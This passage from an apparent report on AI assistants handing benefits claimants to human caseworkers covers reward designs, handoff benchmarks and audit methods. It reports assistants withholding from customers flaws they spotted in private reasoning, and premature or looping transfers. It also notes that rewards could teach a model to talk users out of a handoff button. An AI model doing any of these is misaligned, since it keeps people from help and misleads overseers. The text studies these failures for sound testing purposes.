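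One condition for this collapse is that the model's average chance of being right is below the threshold. An assistant that is right 90% of the time, like GOV.UK Chat, would meet that condition if the threshold were 95%.

The choice of training examples can also make a model answer less often. Before fine-tuning an assistant for T-Tech, Stoianov and colleagues removed examples whose answers contained unsupported claims, but kept all those that ended without an answer. The model made fewer false claims, but answered in fewer test conversations (60.2%, down from 70.5%) and sent more customers back to the general menu (22.9%, up from 15.2%).

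Stoianov and colleagues trained the version they deployed with reinforcement learning and restricted the reward for handoffs. A handoff could earn credit only if the customer's latest message appeared to ask for an operator, or if the question needed no documents and none of the model's attempts had looked up the customer's records. This prevents unnecessary handoffs, but the assistant is also instructed to hand off when a customer rejects its explanation. Such disputes usually involve the customer's records, so the correct handoff would often have scored zero in training.

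This version was tested on conversations that the old bot had passed to staff, and it gave an answer in 88.9% of them. In live use, it closed many more conversations without an operator, but the share of customers who asked for one barely changed, from 11.8% to 11.7%.

A reward that penalizes both kinds of error has worked for a related skill, asking for missing information. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, withheld several facts from each of 300 programming and database tasks and let the model ask a simulated human for them. GPT-5.4 solved 86.0% of the database tasks when it had all the facts, but only 17.3% when it had to notice what was missing and ask. The team then trained a smaller model with a score that fell if it overlooked a gap or asked needless questions. The model got better at asking and at finishing tasks, and the improvement carried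 over between programming and database tasks. Asking for a fact is a much smaller step than a handoff, though, because the person doesn't have to join a queue.

### A proposed reward for a benefits assistant

The following design is a proposal. Developers have tried some of its parts separately, but no published system appears to combine them.

The first part trains the handoff decision indirectly. Before each reply, the assistant writes a hidden estimate *c* of the chance that it can meet the person's need without a human. The simulated conversation then continues without a handoff to show whether it could. If it met the need, *Y* is 1, and otherwise *Y* is 0. The estimate scores:

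1 − (*Y* − *c*)²

Honest estimates score best. If the true chance of success is 70%, an estimate of 70% scores 0.79 on average, while 100% scores 0.70 and 50% scores 0.75. Ordinary code then compares the estimate with the handoff threshold. Che and colleagues recommend this division between model and code, and in their experiments it made models more accurate, better calibrated and more willing to answer. They also reward correct answers, because otherwise a model could get full marks by giving useless answers and estimating a zero chance of success.

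The split also lets an agency change the threshold without retraining the assistant, since code can adjust it to the current state of the queue. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) sets the reward for abstaining to the value of whatever happens next, which for a claimant depends on the phone line. An assistant trained while the line was failing would learn to avoid handoffs, and would keep avoiding them even after the agency hired more clerks.

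Scoring the estimate after every message accounts for the timing of the handoff. When Lorna first reports a missing payment, an estimate of 60% is reasonable. Once she says that she posted the form, the estimate should drop close to zero. An assistant that stays at 60% scores 0.64 on each further message instead of nearly 1. Wang and colleagues found that late handoffs at Alibaba had poor outcomes, which is the main evidence for scoring timing but is only suggestive.

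The next part would score the choice of channel. The assistant would get credit if it connected the person to a channel they can use and somebody answered. Giving out a phone number would earn no credit by itself, as under the rule in *SCOPE*. The simulated claimants would have different needs, such as sign language video or text only, and would reveal them when the assistant offered a choice of channels.

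The assistant should not be rewarded for guessing these needs. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) shows that models trained by reinforcement learning can choose a tool based on a superficial cue in the prompt, although this mostly stopped when the cue matched the task less than about 80% of the time. If nearly all the simulated Deaf claimants wrote short sentences, the assistant might learn to offer sign language to anyone who writes briefly. Varying how the simulated claimants write would reduce this risk. Training a model to choose between channels seems to be largely untried. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (2026) mentions agents with several support options at different costs only as a limitation and future work.

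The last part scores the case summary. A clerk with three chats open needs one because they can't read a transcript as fast as a model can. Another model may need only the transcript. In *The Handoff Tax* (2026), a cheap model scored 85.0 on coding tasks and an expensive one scored 95.0. When the expensive model took over partway with the raw conversation, the score was between 94.0 and 96.0, however late the switch. In *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for sharing work between people and software, a handoff record includes the current status, the next action and anything blocking it. The recipient must also accept the handoff before the work moves, which would help prevent failed handoffs.

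Stoianov and colleagues' formula for scoring replies could also be used to score summaries. It multiplies the share of claims that the evidence supports by (0.3 + 0.7 × the share of needed facts included). A summary with nine of its ten claims supported, but only half of the facts the caseworker needs, scores 0.9 × 0.65, or about 0.59. For Lorna, the needed facts would include the date she posted the form and that she disputes the closure.

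| Part | What earns credit | What developers have tried |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | An honest estimate of success | Che and colleagues, on answering questions |
| Timing | An accurate estimate after every message | Bao and colleagues reward finishing tasks sooner, but not earlier handoffs |
| Channel | A person answers on a channel the claimant can use | Apparently nothing |
| Summary | Supported claims that cover the needed facts | Stoianov and colleagues, on replies to customers |

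The design's main weakness is that it depends on simulated claimants whose needs are chosen by the developers. Dong and colleagues' experiments showed that people who aren't on benefits misjudge what claimants want, so developers should base the simulated cases on real ones whose outcomes the agency knows, and have claimants check the simulated cases.

### Fixed rules and learned judgement

Some handoffs shouldn't depend on training at all. The simplest safeguard is a button that is on the screen from the first message and connects straight to the queue, or books a callback when the office is closed. Because the model has no part in it, the button works even when the model is overconfident or has crashed. Ordinary code can enforce several other rules:

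- **Requests:** once the assistant recognises a typed request for a person, the code starts the handoff and the assistant can't cancel it.
- **Missing access:** if someone asks about their own case and the assistant can't open the file, the code offers a person immediately.
- **Irreversible steps:** the code blocks a new application or a withdrawal until it has recorded the claimant's agreement. This would protect people from a model that has learned to go ahead without a "yes".
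- **Software failure:** if the assistant gets stuck, the person goes to staff. T-Tech's system stops a run after two invalid steps in a row or 16 requests to the model, and technical failures led to handoffs in 0.6% of its conversations.

Fixed rules are useful because people can check them. An auditor can test a button by pressing it, while a model's judgement can change every time developers retrain it. But adding many more rules would mean transferring people who don't need a human, because simple triggers can't distinguish them from people who do. A rule that transfers everyone who types "appeal" would also transfer a man who only wants to know what the word means.

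Fixed rules are therefore best where the trigger is easy to recognise and a missed handoff would do serious harm. Learned judgement has to cover needs that people don't state. A claimant who asks the agency not to send letters to her home may be afraid of someone there, and no list of keywords would reliably detect that. The assistant should be able to use its judgement to make handoffs the rules don't require, but never to block one they do.

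Developers need to ensure that use of the hand-off button doesn't affect the training score. If the score drops whenever a simulated user presses the button, the assistant can score higher by talking users out of pressing it, and it may do the same to real claimants.

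## How handoff behaviour can be tested

A high score in training shows only that an assistant learned what its developers rewarded. Before launch, an agency also needs to test the assistant on conversations that were not used in training. Companies already have such tests for customer service assistants, and most are based on a single design.

### Checking the database

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) has a language model play a customer of a shop or an airline. The model gets hidden instructions describing who the customer is and what they want. The assistant gets a written policy and software tools for looking up and changing orders or flights. When the conversation ends, ordinary code compares the company's database with the one state the right actions would have produced. It also searches the assistant's messages for facts the customer needed, such as the amount of a refund.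 The assistant scores 1 if it passes both checks and 0 otherwise.

This design lets the conversation take any course without requiring a person to judge it. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, solved about 61% of the retail tasks. Five models tested in 2026 solved 81% to 90% of the retail tasks in a successor benchmark, τ²-bench.

Yao and colleagues also measured consistency by running each task several times and estimating the chance that *k* attempts would all succeed. If an assistant succeeds in *c* of *n* attempts, the estimate is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from the *c* successes, divided by the number of ways to choose *k* from all *n*. For example, an assistant that makes the right handoff decision in six of eight attempts scores 75% for one attempt, 54% for two and 21% for four. GPT-4o's retail score fell from 61% for one attempt to about 25% for eight. A claimant usually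 gets one attempt, so the one-attempt score describes her chances. The scores for several attempts show whether people with the same problem would get the same treatment.

The assistants in these tests can transfer the customer to a human, but the database check barely tests whether they should, because a transfer presumably changes no order or booking. The table shows the consequences for tasks that don't require the assistant to mention a particular fact.

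| Right outcome | What the assistant does | Database score |
|---|---|---|
| Issue a refund | Transfers the customer without issuing it | 0 |
| Refuse, because policy forbids the request | Explains the refusal | 1 |
| Refuse, because policy forbids the request | Transfers at once and explains nothing | 1 |
| Transfer, because only a person can help | Gives a useless answer and never transfers | 1 |

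The last row is a missed handoff that received full marks. Failed handoffs don't appear at all, because published transcripts end with a message asking the customer to hold, so nobody can tell whether a person answered.

τ²-bench also comes with a list of ideal actions for each task, and for some telecom tasks the list includes a transfer. Checking the assistant's actions against the list catches a missing transfer, but a check that looks only for the listed actions would overlook an extra one. Purwar and Choudhary (2026), in *MM-tau-p²*, found other faults in this check. It ignores the order of the actions, although an assistant should, for instance, record a claimant's appeal before transferring her. It can also fail an assistant for skipping a step that the conversation made pointless. In one of their runs, the customer lost interest in a product early on, so the assistant never looked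 it up, and the check counted the task as a failure.

### Customers who insist

In *XYEval*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what assistants do when a customer confidently proposes the wrong solution. They added one instruction for the simulated customers in τ²-bench, telling them to say they remembered that a certain action would solve the problem. The customer dropped the idea if the assistant advised against it. In airline tasks, the action was upgrading to business class or cancelling the booking. In telecom tasks, it was a transfer to a human agent if the task needed no human, and turning off international roaming if it did.

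| Model | Airline tasks solved: normally → with bad suggestion | Telecom tasks solved: normally → with bad suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84% → 44% | 97% → 95% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% → 42% | 92% → 66% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 90% → 42% | 97% → 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 86% → 64% | 93% → 95% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% → 52% | 88% → 76% |

The telecom results combine two suggestions and measure only whether the task succeeded, so they aren't transfer rates. Models still differed a lot. Gemini 3.5 Flash lost 26 points, while Claude Opus 4.8 lost none.

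In a harder version, customers stopped insisting only after a full explanation. Wu and colleagues then told the assistants to expect such customers and not to give in to their demands, including demands for "unnecessary human transfers". Some assistants still transferred them. One airline customer wanted compensation for a flight that had already landed. When the assistant explained why it couldn't pay, he asked whether it was calling him a liar and demanded a supervisor, and the assistant transferred him. In a telecom case, the assistant tried every standard fix for picture messages without success, then gave in to repeated demands for a person.

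Wu and colleagues treat the airline transfer as a surrender, which is the wrong way for a benefits agency to score it. Both customers asked for a person, and the telecom customer asked only after the software had no more fixes to suggest. An agency that copied the instruction against unnecessary transfers would teach its assistant to argue with people who want a caseworker. However, the airline customer may wait a long time only to hear a supervisor repeat the refusal. The assistant should tell him so and let him decide.

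The method is much more useful for testing other kinds of bad suggestions. Lorna might write, "I know that if I just apply again, this will be fixed." A good assistant would tell her about the 30-day clock before she did anything. Wu and colleagues found that assistants often spot a bad idea without mentioning it. In τ²-bench, the models' private reasoning identified the flaw or the relevant policy in 92% of conversations on average. In 23% to 34% of those conversations, depending on the Gemini model, the assistant never told the customer. A test therefore has to score what the assistant tells the claimant.

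### Transfers that come too early or go round in circles

*CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) examines 483 conversations in which real people instead of simulated users played the τ²-bench customers. The assistant, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 61% of them. A language model sorted the failures from these and from simulated conversations by main cause. A researcher corrected its labels over three batches of 100, and the last batch needed one correction.

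One of the resulting categories, "premature or looping human transfer", covers an assistant that transfers someone when it could have completed or refused the request itself, and one that keeps invoking a transfer so that the conversation ends or gets stuck. PayPal's assistant did something similar when it kept offering to connect Amy Pollick to a person but never did.

Kantharuban and Mueller give an example of a premature transfer. A customer wanted a refund as a gift card instead of through PayPal, and the assistant correctly said that it was too late to change. The customer replied that this wasn't fair and asked again, and the assistant transferred him. Kantharuban and Mueller think it should have restated the policy or closed the request. That seems right for a gift card, but a claimant who tells an agency that its decision isn't fair may be starting an appeal. An agency can test for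 premature transfers too, but its own caseworkers would have to decide which transfers count as premature.

Two of the other categories are also relevant to handoffs. In one conversation, the assistant changed an item in an order before changing the delivery address. The item change locked the order, so the assistant had to transfer the customer to get the address changed. A test that checked only the last step would count this handoff as reasonable, even though the assistant had created the need for it. In another conversation, a customer gave his user ID, first name and postcode, but the assistant kept asking for his surname, which was part of the ID. A benefits office should transfer someone stuck like this to a person.

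### Simulated customers who distort the result

The same study casts doubt on tests that use simulated people. GPT-5.2 succeeded with 61% of the real participants, but its success rate with simulated ones ranged from 7% to 73%, depending on the simulation software. Simulators also changed the mix of failures, including the share that were unnecessary transfers.

Simulated customers that sounded more human were not necessarily more accurate. When GPT-5.4 Mini played the customer without an added personality, a model acting as judge could nearly always tell it from a person, yet the assistant's success rate was 70%, only 9 points higher than with real participants. One method of adding personalities made the same model much harder to identify, but the success rate fell to 39%, 22 points too low. Simulated customers with another kind of added personality caused 65% of the failures in their conversations,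 compared with 21% for real participants.

An agency should therefore run part of its test with real people and check that the simulated claimants produce similar rates of missed and unnecessary handoffs. If the rates differ, it should fix the simulator before drawing conclusions about the assistant.

### Judges that contradict themselves

Since the database can't show whether a handoff was right, many developers have a language model read the conversation and grade it. Purwar and Choudhary used GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 to grade telecom conversations. In some of these, the customer's SIM card was locked and the assistant couldn't unlock it, so the right action was to find the cause and transfer the customer.

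Both judges gave contradictory verdicts. In one run, a judge wrote that the assistant had succeeded because it had found the lock and transferred the customer appropriately. On a similar conversation with the same instructions, the same judge wrote that the task had failed because the customer had needed a human. Purwar and Choudhary rewrote the instructions so that a locked SIM justified a transfer. This settled two of the cases, but the judge still gave split verdicts on three others.

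With GPT-5 as the judge, pass rates were up to 17 percentage points higher than with GPT-4.1, and the gap was largest in telecom conversations by voice. GPT-5 accepted most transfers, including some that should have counted as failures, on the ground that the assistant had tried everything. Changing the judge could therefore make an assistant appear to improve by 17 points. The judge's errors also fall mostly on hard cases, since those tend to need a person.

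Newer models may judge better, but the question was partly at fault. The judges had to say whether the assistant had resolved the task. When the SIM was locked, the assistant did the right thing but the phone still didn't work, so either answer is defensible. One judge wrote both that the assistant had performed correctly and that the problem remained unresolved.

### Was a handoff warranted, and did one happen?

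*SCOPE* avoids this confusion by separately assessing whether its three-request policy called for a handoff and whether the assistant's last reply made one. The test conversations cover all four combinations in nearly equal numbers.

| | Assistant handed off | Assistant did not |
|---|---|---|
| Handoff warranted | 74 correct handoffs | 69 missed handoffs |
| Handoff not warranted | 70 unnecessary handoffs | 73 correct replies |

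An assistant that transferred everyone or nobody would be right in about half of these conversations. Unnecessary and missed transfers have separate cells, so a developer can see which error the assistant makes.

Weak models judge conversations much more accurately when the question is split into narrower ones. GPT-5.4 nano, a small, cheap model, graded 56% of the conversations correctly when it read the whole policy and 82% when it answered the narrower questions. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reached 91% with the same questions, at about 1/46 of the estimated cost of having Gemini 3.1 Pro read the policy. Another method of generating programs did slightly better than *SCOPE* with two of the three models tested with both methods, so the gain doesn't depend on this particular software.

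An agency should decide for itself what counts as a handoff. In *SCOPE*, a phone number doesn't count. That rule is good for most purposes, but a language model added it while turning a policy written by people into questions. Under the same generated question, a support ticket or a promise that someone will call does count. Dolores Taylor, the Alaskan pensioner, says she requested a callback that never came, and her request would have counted as a successful handoff. A benefits test needs a third question about whether a person with access to the case answered.

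*SCOPE* also scores only the final reply, so an assistant that ignored nine requests and transferred the person after the tenth would be marked correct. To score timing, a test has to apply the first question after every message and count the messages between the first "yes" and the handoff.

### Callers who follow a decision tree

Voice assistants need their own test because they can mishear the fact that makes a handoff necessary. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tests 12 voice systems with simulated callers who speak aloud in 213 scenarios about flights, workplace IT and human resources in health care. Each caller has a goal, a personality and a decision tree that sets the caller's choices in advance. This keeps the caller's behaviour the same on every run, so a difference in the result more likely comes from the assistant.

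The same device could set how a simulated claimant behaves around a handoff. Her tree might have her ask for a person after the first wrong answer, accept a callback if it will come the same day, and hang up if the assistant asks her to repeat herself twice. Without such rules, one simulated claimant might wait while another gave up, and testers would mistake the claimants' patience for the assistant's skill.

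Bogavelli and colleagues also check the callers. Software reviews each conversation before anyone scores the assistant, and reruns it if the caller has strayed from the goal or spoken the wrong words. In a check of four systems, 12% of the conversations needed a rerun.

As in τ-bench, scoring begins by checking whether the database ended in the right state, but a model also judges whether the assistant stuck to its policy and to the facts. The two scores can differ widely. GPT-Realtime-1.5 left the database in the right state 74% of the time but averaged only 0.36 out of 1 for faithfulness. The model judges agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other. None of the judges' questions was about handoffs specifically, but this agreement suggests that model judges can be dependable when developers define each question narrowly and test the judge against people first.

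Callers' accents and background noise made a large difference. Seven of the systems turn speech into text, pass the text to a language model and read out the reply. When callers had a French accent, the task completion rate of these systems fell by 10 percentage points on average, and by 17 for the worst system. With both an accent and café noise, the average drop was 19 points. Three systems that process speech directly lost less than 5 points. An agency that tested only clear recordings of native speakers would miss these drops.

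### A test set for a benefits assistant

No published test covers what a benefits agency needs, but an agency could combine the parts above into one that does. The following proposal assumes an assistant that can read a claimant's file and do simple tasks.

The core of the test is a set of matched pairs of conversations that differ in only one fact. That fact should change the response in most pairs, but not in all of them.

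| First version | Right response | The one change | Right response now |
|---|---|---|---|
| She never sent her periodic report | Explain how to send it late | She posted it three weeks ago | Pass her to a caseworker |
| He missed his interview and can still rebook | Offer new times | He was in hospital and the deadline has passed | Pass him to someone who can excuse it |
| She lost her card | Order a new one | Her partner took it | Offer a person and a safe way to talk |
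| He asks politely when his deposit is due | Give the date | He asks rudely | Give the date |
| She reports a new address in fluent English | Update it | She reports it in broken English | Update it |

The assistant should get credit only if it handles both conversations in a pair correctly. In the first three rows, an assistant that hands everyone off gets half the conversations right but none of the pairs. One that tossed a coin between handing off and answering would get a quarter of the pairs right. Two caseworkers should independently decide the right response to each conversation, then discuss any they disagree on. Claimants should review the cases too.

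A language model can help write new pairs. *SCOPE* uses one to invent conversations in which its program is likely to break the policy, and keeps each conversation only if a second model gives it the same label without seeing the first model's label. These additions improved accuracy on three of its four tasks but made no difference on the escalation task, so caseworkers' memories of cases that went wrong may be a better source.

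Testers should run each case with three kinds of simulated claimant. The first asks for a person in her second message. The second only hints, for example by saying she has already tried that. The third never asks, believes the first plausible answer, thanks the assistant and leaves. Comparing the three shows how much handoff depends on people speaking up. NatWest's detector scored above 90% on a set of trigger phrases, but the third claimant would never type one. Some cases should also involve a misunderstanding, such as when New Yorkers thought the WIC chatbot had taken their application.

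**People writing in a second language.** The agency should pay speakers of its claimants' languages to rewrite the messages in their own English and in their first language. A model told to write bad English would probably produce a caricature. Everything else in the case should stay the same. Bogavelli and colleagues criticise an earlier voice test for changing callers' accents and personalities together, because nobody could then tell which had caused an error. If the claimant needs a person, the test should also check that the assistant arranges an interpreter.

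Testers should make the transfer tool fail in some conversations and then let the conversation continue. The tool might report that the office has closed, that the wait is 50 minutes or that the queue is full, or it might drop the call. When the office is closed, a good assistant says when it opens, books a callback and records that the claimant asked for a person before her deadline. When the queue is long, it tells her the wait and keeps helping while she waits. It should lose marks for promising a person who isn't available, or for deciding after a failed transfer that she didn't need one.

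Testing 200 pairs with three kinds of claimant and three states of the phone line would take 3,600 conversations. Running each one five times to measure consistency would bring the total to 18,000. Software can run that many before every update if code does most of the scoring. Model judges should answer only narrow questions that code can't, and staff should recheck a random sample of their verdicts.

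### Error rates for each group

A single accuracy figure would hide most of what the agency needs to know. Each error has its own denominator:

- **Missed handoffs** are a share of the people who needed a person.
- **Unnecessary handoffs** are a share of those who neither needed one nor asked for one.
- **Failed handoffs** are a share of all the people the assistant tried to pass on.

The agency should report all three for each group of claimants, such as people writing in a second language, people who use a screen reader or relay service, and people in the middle of a renewal. For example, an assistant might miss 78 of 1,000 test claimants who need a person, or about 8%. If 900 of those claimants write fluent English and account for 54 of the misses, their miss rate is 6%. The other 100 write in a second language and account for 24 misses, so their rate is 24%. The overall rate is low only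 because the second group is small.

Results for small groups are also uncertain. With 100 independent cases, a rate of 24% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. That is precise enough to show that the gap in the example is real, but not to tell whether an update has cut the rate to 20%. Running the same 100 cases five times doesn't help with this, because it adds no new situations. The test should therefore include more cases from small groups than their share of claimants would suggest.

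In a test, the developers know each simulated claimant's group because they assigned it. The agency can group real claimants by the needs they have stated, such as through a request for an interpreter.

### Checks after launch

Even a good test contains only problems that somebody thought of. Three kinds of check can find the rest.

The first test is to follow up with people who dealt only with the assistant, the group that Social Security left out of its phone survey. The agency should contact a random sample within a few days to ask whether they got what they came for, and again after their next payment was due, when the effects of a wrong answer would show.

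People who reply may differ from those who don't. Suppose the agency writes to 1,000 people and 400 answer, of whom 40 still have the problem. The failure rate among those who answered is 10%, but if it is 30% among the other 600, the overall rate is 22%. Staff could estimate the overall rate more accurately by phoning or visiting some of the people who didn't answer.

Test callers can check the route to a person from end to end. AARP's informal calls to Social Security revealed faults that no official figure showed. An agency could do this systematically, with calls in different languages, through relay services and at different times of day. Each caller would have an invented case file and keep going until somebody answered or the attempt failed. To check whether warm transfers work in practice, the caller would note the wait, whether the employee had received the summary, and whether the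 employee could open the file and act on it.

Estimating a failure rate of around 20% to within 5 points requires about 250 such attempts. Each one takes a place that a real claimant could have had, so the agency should spread them out and end each call as soon as the employee has shown they can help. Outside groups can test the general line in the same way, but without invented case files they can't check whether staff can fix anything.

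The most important check is whether people received what they were entitled to. A claimant may rate a conversation highly, never call back and still lose money she was owed. Caseworkers should take a random sample of people who used the assistant, including those it never handed off, and review their cases from the beginning, looking for mistaken closures, payments that resumed late, unnecessary new applications and appeal deadlines that passed without a warning. The review should also cover people who reached a human, because Lively, in Massachusetts, reached a supervisor and still lost the benefit.

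Some of these losses would have happened without an assistant. To measure the assistant's effect, the agency could introduce it in randomly chosen offices first and compare the share of eligible people who keep their benefits. Indiana's staged introduction made a similar comparison possible, but Wu and Meyer published theirs many years later. An agency should check the results every month and decide before launch how large a fall in that share would make it stop using the assistant. It also needs to keep enough trained caseworkers to take the work back if it stops.
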